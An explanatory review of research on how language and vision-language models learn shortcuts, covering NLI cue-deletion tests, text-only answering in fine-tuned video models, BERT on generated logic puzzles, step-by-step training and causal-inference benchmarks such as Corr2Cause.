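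GPT-4o dates from 2024, and HANS scores for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. The nearest recent evidence is *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026), which deleted all the nouns from sentence pairs and measured how much of eight language models' advantage over guessing survived. RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI, included for comparison, kept 72% of its advantage, so it still labelled about 73% of the pairs correctly. The seven language models that answered directly kept between 36% and 70%. On ANLI, where people wrote the hypotheses to fool strong models, RoBERTa and these seven models all kept less than 30%. The eighth model, Grok 4.7, reasons before it answers, and it kept about as much on ANLI as on MNLI (38% and 43%), though it was tested on only 400 items from each.

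The models might have seen MNLI during pretraining, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also made new pairs from text written after 1 September 2026. Some imitated MNLI's style and others avoided its known cues. When the nouns were deleted, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others. When everything except nouns and verbs was deleted, including words like "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept more of it on the pairs that avoided the cues. This pattern is what one would expect if the models use the cues, though most of the pairs were checked by only one volunteer and the two styles also differed in other ways, such as length.

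With the sentences intact, the same models scored 93% to 98% on the pairs without cues, so they can evidently make the inference. When half the sentence is missing, a cue may be the best evidence left, and a model that uses it then may not need it when the sentence is complete. A partial-input test therefore doesn't show whether a model ignores the rest of the input when it has everything. A recent study of video models addresses that question more directly.

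### Video questions answered without the video

In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned language models that take video as well as text. Most of their experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Something-Something v2 (SSv2), a collection of short clips with labels like "opening something" or "moving something up". They turned each clip into a multiple-choice question whose options involve the same objects but differ in what happens to them. A single frame usually doesn't show whether someone is opening a box or closing it.

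Their blind test gives a model the question and options but no video. Before any fine-tuning, they ran this test on the base model three times per question, shuffling the options, and discarded the questions it answered correctly all three times. This removed about a tenth of the questions and left 56,922 for training. They filtered the test questions the same way, including those from Perception Test, a benchmark with different videos and freely written options.

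They then fine-tuned the model with SFT and a LoRA adapter. The last row of the table is for their remedy, VETO, described below.

| | SSv2, with video | SSv2, text only | Perception Test, with video | Perception Test, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.1% | 19.3% | 61.1% | 21.3% |
| SFT | 89.6% | 49.8% | 61.1% | 38.3% |
| VETO | 89.2% | 25.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

On SSv2, supervised fine-tuning taught the model to answer half the questions without the video, but the gain in accuracy from adding the video also grew, from 29.8 to 39.8 points. On Perception Test, text-only accuracy rose by 17.0 points while accuracy with the video did not change, so the gain from the video shrank from 39.8 to 22.8 points.

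Only about 5 of the 17.0 points gained on Perception Test are above the 33% that guessing would give on its three-option questions. The base model scores below 33% because the filter kept the questions it tends to get wrong without the video, so almost any change to its blind guesses, even a random one, would move the score back towards 33%. The result on SSv2 is more secure, since 49.8% is nearly twice what guessing would give.

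Other measurements on Perception Test support the claim that the model came to rely more on text. Shin and colleagues measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the answer options, with 100% meaning that all options look equally likely. Without the video, the base model scored about 82% and the fine-tuned model 33%, so fine-tuning had made the model much more confident in its answers even when the video was missing. They also gave the models the full input but blocked the connections that carry information from the video to the text. The base model kept 25% of its correct answers and the fine-tuned model kept 46%, which suggests that the fine-tuned model still used the video but less of its accuracy depended on it.

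Perception Test was also one of the worst cases for SFT. Accuracy with the video rose on four of five other benchmarks, by 1.8 to 11.8 points, and fell on the fifth. The largest gain was on AoTBench, which tests whether a model can tell the direction of time in a video. Something useful therefore carried over from SSv2 along with the shortcut.

### Why filtering did not prevent it

The filter removes questions that the base model can already answer from the text. It can't remove patterns that the base model hasn't yet learned, and fine-tuning can teach those patterns. The shortcut appeared in the first pass through the data and with as few as 1,000 training questions. It also appeared in all seven video models tested, and each learned to answer at least another fifth of the SSv2 test questions without the video.

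Shin and colleagues don't say what the pattern is, but part of it may come from how they built the questions. Half of their 16 groups of actions contain only two actions, such as opening and closing. To get four options for questions from these groups, they added two fillers that are never correct. These questions make up 43% of the test, and a model that learns to ignore the fillers can get half of them right by guessing. That alone would raise blind accuracy from about 26% to 36%. The base model has no information about which options are fillers, so the filter would miss this shortcut.

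It can't be the whole explanation, because the model reached 49.8%. Text-only accuracy also rose, by 8.1 and 11.6 points, when the researchers fine-tuned on two other datasets, NExT-QA and STAR, whose options are freely written. Shuffling the order of the options during training made almost no difference.

### Keeping the shortcut out of the update

The remedy leaves the data alone and restricts how fine-tuning can change the weights, which with LoRA means restricting the added term BAx. VETO first runs the base model on 400 questions without video and records the inputs x that reach each layer. It then finds the directions that account for 95% of their total squared length. On average there are about 250 such directions, out of 3,584 in most layers. If the columns of a matrix U are these directions, then after every training step VETO replaces A with

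A(I − UUᵀ).

For any x that lies entirely along those directions, BAx is now zero, so the layer gives the same output as in the base model. A video shifts part of the input outside those directions, and training can still change how the layer responds to that part.

On SSv2, VETO's accuracy was 0.4 points lower than SFT's, and its text-only accuracy ended at chance. With the video, VETO scored 3.2 points higher than SFT on Perception Test and 1.5 to 3.4 points higher on the other five benchmarks. Accuracy with the video is the more informative result, because the low text-only scores are partly due to the setup. VETO is designed to preserve the base model's responses to text, and the filter had selected questions where those responses tend to be wrong.

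The choice of directions matters, since blocking the same number of random directions had no effect on the shortcut. Removing the text directions from an ordinary fine-tuned model after training also got rid of most of the shortcut, but accuracy on SSv2 fell to 82.4%. That model had come to depend on the text directions, whereas a model trained without them learned another way to nearly match the ordinary model's original accuracy.

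VETO also stops a model from learning legitimate new uses of text, so it would presumably hurt performance on tasks that require learning new facts about how questions are worded. Shin and colleagues tested it only on multiple-choice questions.

### When a shortcut is a reasonable prior

One can object that using such regularities is reasonable. A good forecaster starts with how common each outcome is and adjusts for the evidence. If "opening" is the right answer more often than "closing", a model should favor it when the clip is unclear, and training that rewards accuracy will teach it to do so.

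Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, give a formula that makes the trade-off precise. Suppose an example has some relevant content and a cue s, which are independent of each other once the label is known. For a label Y that is either 1 or 0, a model that has learned its training data perfectly computes

log-odds of Y = log-odds from the content alone + λ(s), where λ(s) = log [P(s | Y = 1) / P(s | Y = 0)].

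Suppose the content of a sentence pair makes contradiction half as likely as the alternative, but the hypothesis contains "never", which is four times as common in contradictions. The odds become 2 to 1 in favour of contradiction. On data like the training data, contradiction is then the best answer and is right two thirds of the time. If "never" is equally common under both labels where the model is used, the cue's weight λ should be zero, and answering contradiction is right only one third of the time. If nobody knows how common the cue will be under each label, ignoring it is safest.

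So the objection is right when the regularity also holds in use, as some do. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that language models could answer many yes-or-no biomedical questions without the passages that contain the evidence. A classifier trained on the wording of the questions could not, so the models most likely used medical knowledge, which remains true outside the benchmark. A blind test alone would not distinguish such knowledge from an annotation artifact. The link between "never" and contradiction, by contrast, comes from the habits of people paid to write three sentences quickly, so there is little reason to expect it in other text.

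Shin and colleagues raise this objection, and their results support a second reply. If the text pattern had been helping the model with unclear clips, removing it should have reduced accuracy even on SSv2, where the pattern holds. VETO removed most of it, and accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. Someone who will only use the model on questions built like those in SSv2 has no strong reason to mind the shortcut, but gains almost nothing from it. Even a perfectly reliable pattern in how the options are worded would contain no information about how objects move.

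## Logic puzzles that BERT could solve but did not learn to

Many of the cues in MNLI come from the habits of the people who wrote it. A program can instead generate any number of logic puzzles with fixed wording and exact answers. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT on such puzzles and found that it still learned cues. These came from the logic of the puzzles, so changing the wording would not have removed them.

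### SimpleLogic

The puzzles, called SimpleLogic, describe a person named Alice. Each has facts ("Alice is lonely"), rules ("If lonely, then tame") and a query, such as whether Alice is dull. The answer is true if the query follows from the facts and rules, and false otherwise. A puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150 and has up to four times as many rules as adjectives. Each rule has one to three conditions and one conclusion. The adjectives are arbitrary labels, so knowing what "lonely" means doesn't help.

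A simple procedure called forward chaining solves every puzzle. It applies all the rules whose conditions hold, adds their conclusions to the facts, and repeats until the query appears or nothing new follows. In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, and the query is whether she is dull.

1. If lonely, then tame.
2. If tame, then friendly.
3. If friendly, then dull.
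4. If elegant and tender, then homely.

Only rule 1 applies in the first round, and it adds "tame". Rule 2 adds "friendly" in the second round, and rule 3 adds "dull" in the third, so the answer is true. If the query were "homely", the answer would be false, because nothing makes Alice elegant. The depth of a true query is the number of rounds it needs, which is three for "dull". For a false query, depth is how far one has to search before every possible proof fails. Depths in SimpleLogic range from 0 to 6. The full version of this puzzle has dozens of rules, most of which the proof doesn't use.

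### A BERT that solves every puzzle

BERT has the capacity to solve these puzzles, so its failures must have another cause. Zhang and colleagues chose BERT's weights by hand and proved that a BERT with n layers can solve any SimpleLogic-style puzzle that needs up to n − 2 steps. Their hand-built copy of the standard 12-layer BERT solved every puzzle up to depth 10.

The first layer turns each rule into a vector with four slots, one for each condition and one for the conclusion. A slot holds a code for its adjective and a number that records whether the network has proved it. If a rule has fewer than three conditions, dummy conditions that are always true fill the gaps. Each later layer performs one round of forward chaining. Its attention mechanism, which lets one part of the input read from another, looks for each condition among the facts and the conclusions of the other rules. It returns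 a value between 0.8 and 1 if the network has proved that adjective, and between 0 and 0.2 if it hasn't. From the values a, b and c of a rule's three conditions, the layer then computes

10 · [ReLU(a + b + c − 2.3) − ReLU(a + b + c − 2.4)],

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Three proved conditions add up to at least 2.4, so the result is 1 and the network marks the conclusion as proved. If even one condition is unproved, the sum is at most 2.2 and the result is 0.

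So the intended rule fits inside BERT. That doesn't mean that training will find it.

### Two ways to draw puzzles

Drawing puzzles uniformly from all the possible ones would make a poor training set, because over 99.99% of them would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other methods:

- **Rule-Priority (RP)** picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills them in at random, and then works out the answer by forward chaining.
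- **Label-Priority (LP)** first decides at random which adjectives are true and which are false, then draws facts and rules that agree with those decisions.

Either method can produce any puzzle in SimpleLogic, and the same procedure solves them all. The researchers generated 560,000 puzzles with each method, spread evenly across depths, and fine-tuned BERT on each set. They also trained a model on both sets together and tested it on LP*, a slightly altered version of LP that tends to produce puzzles with more alternative proofs. The table gives accuracy by depth.

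| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP | RP | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| RP | LP | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| LP | LP | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| LP | RP | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | LP* | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

Each model did very well on new puzzles generated the same way as its training puzzles, and much worse on puzzles generated a different way. Adding the second kind to the training data fixed that failure, but the model still failed on puzzles generated a third way.

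The LP-trained model was more accurate on RP puzzles of depth 6 than on those of depth 2. A model that used forward chaining with occasional errors would show the opposite pattern, since longer proofs give it more chances to make one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. This may be too strong for the RP-trained model, which got 99.3% of LP puzzles right at depth 2. It might have learned to chain a few steps and relied on cues for the deeper puzzles.

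### Why the number of rules gives the answer away

Adding a rule to a puzzle can make more statements provable but never fewer, a property logicians call monotonicity. A randomly chosen query is therefore more likely to be true in a puzzle with more rules. Among RP puzzles with 38 rules, 49.9% of the queries are true, compared with 92.7% among those with 80, so a model can guess fairly well by counting the rules. The same cue appeared in RP, LP and uniformly drawn puzzles.

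Zhang and colleagues call any such property a statistical feature. Another is the average length of the rules, because a rule with three conditions is less likely to apply than a rule with one. Features can also combine into cues too complicated to list. Unlike the annotation artifacts in MNLI, the link between the number of rules and the answer will appear in almost any sample unless somebody removes it.

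The strength of a cue, and sometimes its direction, still depends on how one samples the puzzles. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, measured several cues in RP and LP puzzles they generated themselves. The number of rules correlated positively with a true answer in both sets (0.28 in RP and 0.42 in LP). The number of facts had a correlation of 0.12 in RP but −0.17 in LP, even though adding a fact or a rule to a puzzle can never make a provable query unprovable. The number of times the query's adjective appears in the puzzle was one of the best cues in RP, at 0.43, but nearly useless in LP, at −0.07. A model that learned to use these cues in one set would often answer incorrectly in the other.

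### The cost of removing the cues

Zhang and colleagues tested whether BERT was using the number of rules by making a balanced version of RP, in which half the puzzles are true for each number of rules up to 80. At depth 6, the original RP-trained model scored 95.5% on ordinary RP puzzles and 88.3% on balanced ones. The researchers attribute the whole drop to counting rules, but the balanced puzzles may also be a little harder, because a model trained on them scored lower on them (94.4%) than on ordinary ones (97.0%). Better evidence comes from transfer to LP, where training on balanced puzzles raised accuracy at depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%. Removing this one cue therefore improved transfer, but the model still got almost a third of those LP puzzles wrong.

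Balancing true and false puzzles requires generating many more than are kept, because the rarer answer limits the size of the balanced set. Only about 170 of the 2,322 RP puzzles with 80 rules are false, so a balanced set can keep only about 340 of them. If a share p of the puzzles with some property are true, and p is more than half, a balanced set as large as the original takes 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many puzzles. Balancing the number of rules up to 80 took ten times the original data, or 5.6 million puzzles. Going up to 110 rules would have taken over 100 times the original data.

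Several cues together predict the answer better than one, which makes them harder to balance:

| Puzzles with | Share that are true | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| 15 facts and an average rule length of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times |
| The same, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

These are minimum figures, because each row balances just one combination of values. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all the statistical features at once is computationally infeasible.

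That estimate assumes that cues are removed by discarding puzzles. Vompa and Tammet edited puzzles instead. For example, they deleted a rule that the proof needed and added an irrelevant one, which changed the answer but kept the number of rules the same. Adding the edited copies to RP cut the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.277 to 0.019. Some cues remained, and a model might learn to recognize the edited puzzles and keep using the old cues for the rest.

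Removing cues from the training puzzles also did not help by itself. Vompa and Tammet trained small networks from scratch on RP and tested their direct answers on LP. For depths up to 6, removing the cues raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points when the training data also included written-out proofs, but gave no gain on average without the proofs. The researchers suggest that if a model can lower its loss only by using cues, removing them leaves it nothing to learn from.

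*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained networks on a related task, searching graphs. One network was trained on a naive random sample of problems, and another on a sample with equal shares of problems at each lookahead, meaning how far ahead the network has to search. The second network was nearly perfect on all the test sets, including those drawn in other ways. But after training on lookaheads of up to 12, it could manage 13 and 14 and nothing longer. Careful sampling can evidently prevent the kind of failure that BERT showed, at least for problems no larger than those in the training data.

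### Training on the steps

BERT had to answer each puzzle without writing out intermediate steps. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, tested whether training on those steps would stop a model from learning the cues. They first repeated the BERT experiment and got a similar failure. The RP-trained model scored 95.9% on RP and 50.0% on LP at depth 6. They then fine-tuned BART, a model of similar size that can generate text, in two ways.

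The first version wrote a whole proof followed by the answer. After training on RP, it averaged 84.5% on RP and 75.2% on LP, worse than BERT on both. The version trained on LP answered "false" too often on deep puzzles, apparently because it had picked up another cue, that deep puzzles in the data are more often false.

The second version generated one step at a time. BART output an applicable rule, an ordinary program applied it and added the conclusion to the puzzle, and the updated puzzle became BART's input for the next step. This version averaged at least 99.8% on every test set, regardless of which set it was trained on.

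A likely reason is that the cues are useless for this task. The number of rules helps predict whether the query is true, but not which rule applies next. Each step is also as short in a deep puzzle as in a shallow one. The program did part of the work by keeping track of what BART had proved and rejecting rules that didn't apply, though BART rarely suggested one. The comparison between the two versions is also imperfect, because they learned from proofs built in different ways and the whole-proof version never mastered even the puzzles it trained on. One of the stepwise version's few remaining errors came from pretraining. BART sometimes wrote "courageous" where the rule had "fearless", as if the words still had their ordinary meanings.

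Written steps can also introduce new shortcuts. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* compared two ways of training small networks to work out arithmetic expressions step by step. One let the network see everything it had written so far, while the other, the recursive model, solved each subproblem in a fresh context and passed back only the result. The researchers planted six cues in the written steps. One was an intermediate result that always equalled the final answer during training.

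The networks with access to all their steps scored at least 99.7% when the cues matched the answer. When the cues no longer matched, they scored between 0.3% and 14.7%, and most of their answers were the ones the cues indicated. The recursive models had no access to the cues and scored between 86.0% and 99.7%. The gap also appeared without planted cues, on calculations one and a half to two times as long as the training limit, where the networks with access to all their steps scored 14.2% and the recursive models scored 99.6%.

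In these experiments, somebody had to supply the steps, but *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a network can discover them by RL. The network is given two chains of links and a starting point, and must find the end of the chain that contains that point. The paper proves that a simplified one-layer network, rewarded only for the right final answer, learns to follow the chain link by link and can then handle longer chains than it trained on. This works only if enough of the training examples start near the end of a chain, because without these easy examples, learning becomes infeasible as the chains get longer.

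### What still holds for reasoning models

The leading language models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Even for these models, a high score on randomly generated puzzles is weak evidence of having learned the rules of logic because, as Zhang and colleagues argue, the puzzles contain cues that follow from logic itself. Their more general conclusion, that learning to reason from data is difficult because nobody can remove all the cues, holds up less well. The stepwise BART learned from data full of these cues and transferred almost perfectly. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning on reasoning steps in ordinary language carried over to out-of-distribution tests with long chains.

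Language models are still weak at answering these puzzles directly. Vompa and Tammet gave RP and LP puzzles to open models with about 30 billion parameters, with no fine-tuning on the task. Qwen 3 scored above 90% on both sets when it wrote out its steps, but when the models had to answer immediately, their accuracy on LP fell to chance from depth 2 onwards. Eight layers are enough in principle for depth 6, according to the theorem about the hand-built BERT, but the small networks that Vompa and Tammet trained needed up to 128 layers before their direct answers were as accurate as their written-out ones.

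Writing out the steps doesn't guarantee a sound proof either. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on puzzles written in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Each set of rules came with one provable query and one unprovable query, so models couldn't tell which was which by counting rules. All the models did well on shallow puzzles, but most were close to chance beyond depth 10. The best, GPT-5.5, scored 67% at depth 20. As the puzzles got deeper, many models answered "unprovable" more often. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable queries, but its reasoning summaries identified the missing fact for only 34 of them.

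This failure differs from BERT's. Answering "unprovable" gains nothing on a balanced test, so it looks more like a default answer than a response to a cue. The deepest puzzles were also about 62,000 tokens long, and when Al-Negheimish and colleagues varied length and depth separately, increasing either one lowered accuracy. Depth alone may not be much of an obstacle, though. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of 16 open-weight models were nearly perfect on simple chains of up to 128 steps. The models had trouble with contradictory premises and irrelevant rules, and SimpleLogic puzzles are full of irrelevant rules.

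## Inferring causes from correlations stated in text

A SimpleLogic puzzle includes the rules the model needs, but scientists usually have to work out what causes what, often from correlations. Only some patterns of correlation are enough to determine this. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), Jin, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned language models to recognize those patterns. The best model answered almost every new question correctly, but did much worse when the researchers reworded the questions or renamed the variables.

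### What correlations can show

If A and B are correlated, A may cause B, B may cause A, or something else may cause both, and the correlation alone isn't enough to tell which. For example, ice cream sales rise and fall with swimming pool attendance because hot weather raises both.

A third variable sometimes can. In an example from Jin and colleagues, A is eating junk food, B is watching television and C is obesity. A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. Suppose also that no other variables are involved and that causes never run in a circle. Then there is no direct link between A and B, and each has a direct link with C, which leaves four possibilities:

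| Causal graph | Are A and B correlated? | And among people with the same C? |
|---|---|---|
| A → C → B | Yes | No |
| A ← C ← B | Yes | No |
| A ← C → B | Yes | No |
| A → C ← B | No | Yes |

Only the last graph fits, so junk food and television both cause obesity in this example. A common effect like C is called a collider. Colliders have an odd property, shown in the last column. Among obese people, those who eat no junk food are more likely to watch a lot of television, because something else must account for their obesity.

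If A and B had been correlated overall but independent among people with the same C, the first three graphs would all have fitted. A causes C in only one of them, so the claim that it does would not follow.

The conclusion about junk food also depends on there being no hidden variables. If stress made people both eat junk food and gain weight, and junk food itself had no effect on weight, the correlations would be the same.

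For larger sets of variables, there is a standard procedure called the PC algorithm. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, break it into four steps:

1. Draw a line between every two variables, then remove the line if the two are independent, either outright or when some other variables are held fixed.
2. Find the colliders. If X and Y have no line between them but both connect to Z, and Z was not among the variables held fixed to make them independent, point both lines at Z.
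3. Add any other arrows that must go one way, because the opposite direction would create a circle or a new collider.
4. Check whether the claim is true in every graph that is still possible.

### Corr2Cause

Jin and colleagues used this theory to generate a dataset called Corr2Cause. A program produced all 6,325 distinct graphs with two to six variables and sorted them into 2,376 classes, each containing graphs that imply the same correlations. For each class, it described the correlations in words and made six kinds of claim about pairs of variables: that one directly causes the other (in either direction), that one indirectly causes the other (in either direction), that they have a common cause, or that they have a common effect. A claim counts as valid only if it is true in every graph in the class. Without duplicates, the dataset has 207,972 items, of which 18.57% are valid.

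A model that always answered "invalid" would get 84.77% of the test items right, so the main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's "valid" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of valid claims it finds) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Guessing at random scores 20.38 out of 100, and always answering "valid" scores about 26. None of the 17 models did much better before fine-tuning on this task. GPT-4 scored 29.08, and the best model, a version of BART already fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 33.38.

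Fine-tuning on Corr2Cause raised the scores enormously, but much of the gain disappeared on two altered versions of the test:

| Fine-tuned model | Original test (F1) | Paraphrased claims | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.74 | 55.45 | 67.87 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.92 | 52.24 | 49.47 |
| GPT-2 | 89.18 | 56.76 | 31.70 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.52 | 65.01 | 46.96 |

Neither change affects the causal question. The paraphrases change wording, for example from "A directly causes B" to "A directly affects B", but don't change the correlations. Renaming reverses the alphabet, so A becomes Z and B becomes Y. The answer depends only on which variables are independent of which, so the four steps are the same as before, and obesity is a common effect of the other two variables whether its letter is C or X.

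One paraphrase doesn't quite match the original claim, though. "B is a cause for A, but not a direct one" became "B influences A through some mediator(s)", which could be true even if B also affects A directly. This might explain a small part of the drop on paraphrased claims, but none of the drop on renamed variables.

Jin and colleagues chose the two changes because they had found cues in the data. Phrases such as "a cause for" and "a direct one" are especially common in invalid items, as are some that contain a variable's name, such as "for D but". Alphabetical order may have been another cue. The program allowed arrows only from earlier variables to later ones. If the letters follow that order, a claim that a later letter causes an earlier one is never valid, and a model can reject it without reading the correlations. After the alphabet is reversed, the claims that are never valid are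 those in which an earlier letter causes a later one.

After the renaming, RoBERTa's F1 on claims about direct causes was still about 74, so it can't have relied on the alphabet alone. Its F1 on the two kinds of claim about indirect causes fell to 45 and 29, mainly because it rejected valid claims. Its overall scores on both altered tests were still far above guessing, so it had learned more than the exact phrases, but not a procedure that ignores names and wording.

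Newer models that reason before answering do fairly well on Corr2Cause without being fine-tuned on it. When Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar explained the PC algorithm in a single prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66.28 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.57. Giving each step its own prompt raised the scores to 83.83 and 79.83. Since the prompts supplied the procedure, these results show how well the models could carry it out but leave open whether they would have thought of using it. Both models date from early 2025, and current ones would probably score higher.

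### Training on rules and counterfactuals

A model might learn something more general from the rules of causal inference than from the answers to one kind of question. Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, tried this with transitivity, the rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. They trained a small network from scratch on chains of three to six variables, then tested it on chains of up to nine, with some causal links reversed and the sentences shuffled. A network trained only on chains without reversed links got 61% of the nine-variable questions right, where guessing would give about 50%. Adding chains with reversed links to the training data raised this to 76%.

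They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the transitivity examples, and its F1 on Corr2Cause rose from 18 to 37 without training on that dataset. Fine-tuning on d-separation, the rule for telling from a causal graph which variables are independent, raised F1 only to 20. This is odd, because solving Corr2Cause means applying d-separation in reverse, while transitivity matters mostly once the graph is known. The model therefore probably improved at one part of the task without learning the whole procedure.

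Other researchers have trained models on counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different. In *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a party where the host hands out candies. Dave is happy if he gets at least ten candies or if Anna and Bill are both happy. An ordinary question gives the number of candies each person got and asks whether Dave is happy. The counterfactual question asks whether he would be happy if Anna were unhappy however many candies she got.

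They fine-tuned a small language model, Phi-3 mini, on both kinds of question with either SFT or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows average error rates relative to the base model on problems about cancer treatment, power-line faults and school mathematics. A value of 1 means as many errors as the base model.

| Relationships in training | Relationship tested | SFT | DPO |
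|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | A → B | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| A → B | Another cause → B | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| A → B, B → C | A → C | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| A → B, A → C | B → C | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| A → C, B → C | A → B | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| A → B | A → another effect | 1.17 | 1.62 |

Errors fell by at least a third when the training questions had asked about the same effect. Otherwise, they fell by 10% at most, and they increased when the questions paired a familiar cause with a new effect. The models seem to have learned how to work out particular effects rather than a general way to answer counterfactual questions.

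Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, turned such questions into short computer programs with a hidden value. Suppose the hidden value r is a whole number from 2 to 8. If x is 15 or less, the program returns r − x. If x is larger, it returns x + r when r is below 5 and r × x otherwise. With x = 10, it returned −4. To work out what it would have returned with x = 20, one first has to infer from r − 10 = −4 that r is 6, and then run the program again with the new x, which gives 6 × 20 = 120. If the question revealed r, one would only have to run the program with the new x.

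They trained Qwen2.5-7B on programs with simple if-else conditions. For SFT, a larger model wrote out solutions to imitate, while RL rewarded correct final answers. These are the percentages of questions answered exactly right:

| Test programs | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
| Longer if-else programs | 28.2% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Several hidden values | 17.9% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
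| While loops | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

RL also improved accuracy on word problems with a hidden quantity, but SFT did not. According to another language model's grading of the written reasoning, the RL-trained models usually followed the right strategy on unfamiliar programs and then made mistakes in the calculation. The SFT models more often abandoned the strategy, for instance by assuming a value for r. Still, 8.1% on loops is weak, given that the larger model that wrote the SFT solutions scored 63.1%.

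RL needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, gave models a complete causal graph with all its probabilities and asked them to calculate other probabilities from it. RL generalized to other types of causal question better than SFT did in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, but not in one with 3 billion. The smallest model rarely calculated correctly before training, and RL taught it to guess without calculating. The SFT models had to answer without writing out any steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL.

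*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) reports the highest scores. Its questions also supply the causal graph and the necessary probabilities, and ask for the size of an effect and a yes-or-no answer. After a short initial round of SFT, a model with 14 billion parameters scored 51.0%. Further SFT raised this to 70.2%, and the best RL method raised it to 93.5%. OpenAI's o3, with no such training, scored 55.4%. When another model rephrased the questions, the average score of the two RL-trained models fell from about 93% to 85.7%, a much smaller drop than the fine-tuned models showed on Corr2Cause.

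However, the answer to the paper's own sample question looks wrong. There, "appearance" is high with a probability of 43.58% when traffic congestion is low and 5.11% when congestion is high, and nothing else influences appearance. The question asks whether, in cases of low congestion, high congestion would have made a high appearance more likely. High congestion would have made it less likely, but the answer key has "yes". None of the six models tested without this training scored above 32% on questions of this type, as one would expect if the key often has the same mistake. If it does, training partly taught the model the dataset's convention, and the comparison underrates o3.

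### Procedures and physical systems

A model could master all of these tasks without knowing how anything in particular works. The PC algorithm applies equally to junk food and to variables called A and B because it contains no facts about either. With enough data, a model could use it to find out whether a ball's starting speed affects where the ball stops, but predicting where it stops takes a theory of the system, including friction and collisions. Success at inferring causes is therefore not evidence that a model can make such predictions.

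Some causal knowledge is very simple, such as that rain makes people use umbrellas and not the reverse. Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *What's Missing in Vision-Language Models?*, showed models a picture with two captions that differed only in which event caused the other. Most models chose the right caption about half the time, no better than guessing, while people were right 98% to 99% of the time. Many of the same models were good at recognizing the objects and activities in the pictures. One possible reason is that only 0.08% of the captions in LAION-400M, a large collection used to train such models, explicitly mention a cause. But Qwen3-VL chose correctly only 42% of the time on one of the two tests, and a lack of causal knowledge alone should not make a model worse than guessing. Part of the problem may be that the researchers obtained the answers by comparing how strongly a model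 favoured each caption.

Fine-tuning on captions with the causes reversed improved accuracy, including on pictures from a different dataset. The improvement could come from another shortcut. All the captions came from questions beginning with "why", so the event in the question is always the effect, and it is often something a person is doing. A model could do well on both datasets by treating the person's action as the effect, without knowing what causes it.

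*CausalPool* (Cui, 2025) tested knowledge of a physical system more directly, using 16,384 simulated clips of a single ball on a pool table. Some questions were about what happened in the clip, and others were about what would have happened if, for example, the ball had started faster. Cui fine-tuned the vision language model Qwen3-VL-4B on one kind of question at a time. Guessing would give 25% accuracy on either kind.

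| Training questions | Accuracy on counterfactuals | Accuracy on descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 27% | about 38% |
| Counterfactuals only | 70% | 45% |
| Descriptions only | 38% | 84% |

A model should need to know the ball's original path to predict how a change would alter it. Yet in one case, the model trained on counterfactuals correctly predicted the result of reversing the ball's velocity but wrongly answered that the ball had hit a wall in the clip. Cui concludes that the model had learned to answer from the wording of the questions and largely ignored the video.

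That is plausible, but the accuracies don't establish it. The model might have extracted the ball's position and speed from the video without learning to connect them to the descriptive questions. Asking the counterfactual questions without the video, as Shin and colleagues did with their video questions, would help distinguish these explanations. Cui also concludes that SFT is not enough to give a model a robust understanding of physics, but one small model and one kind of scene are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

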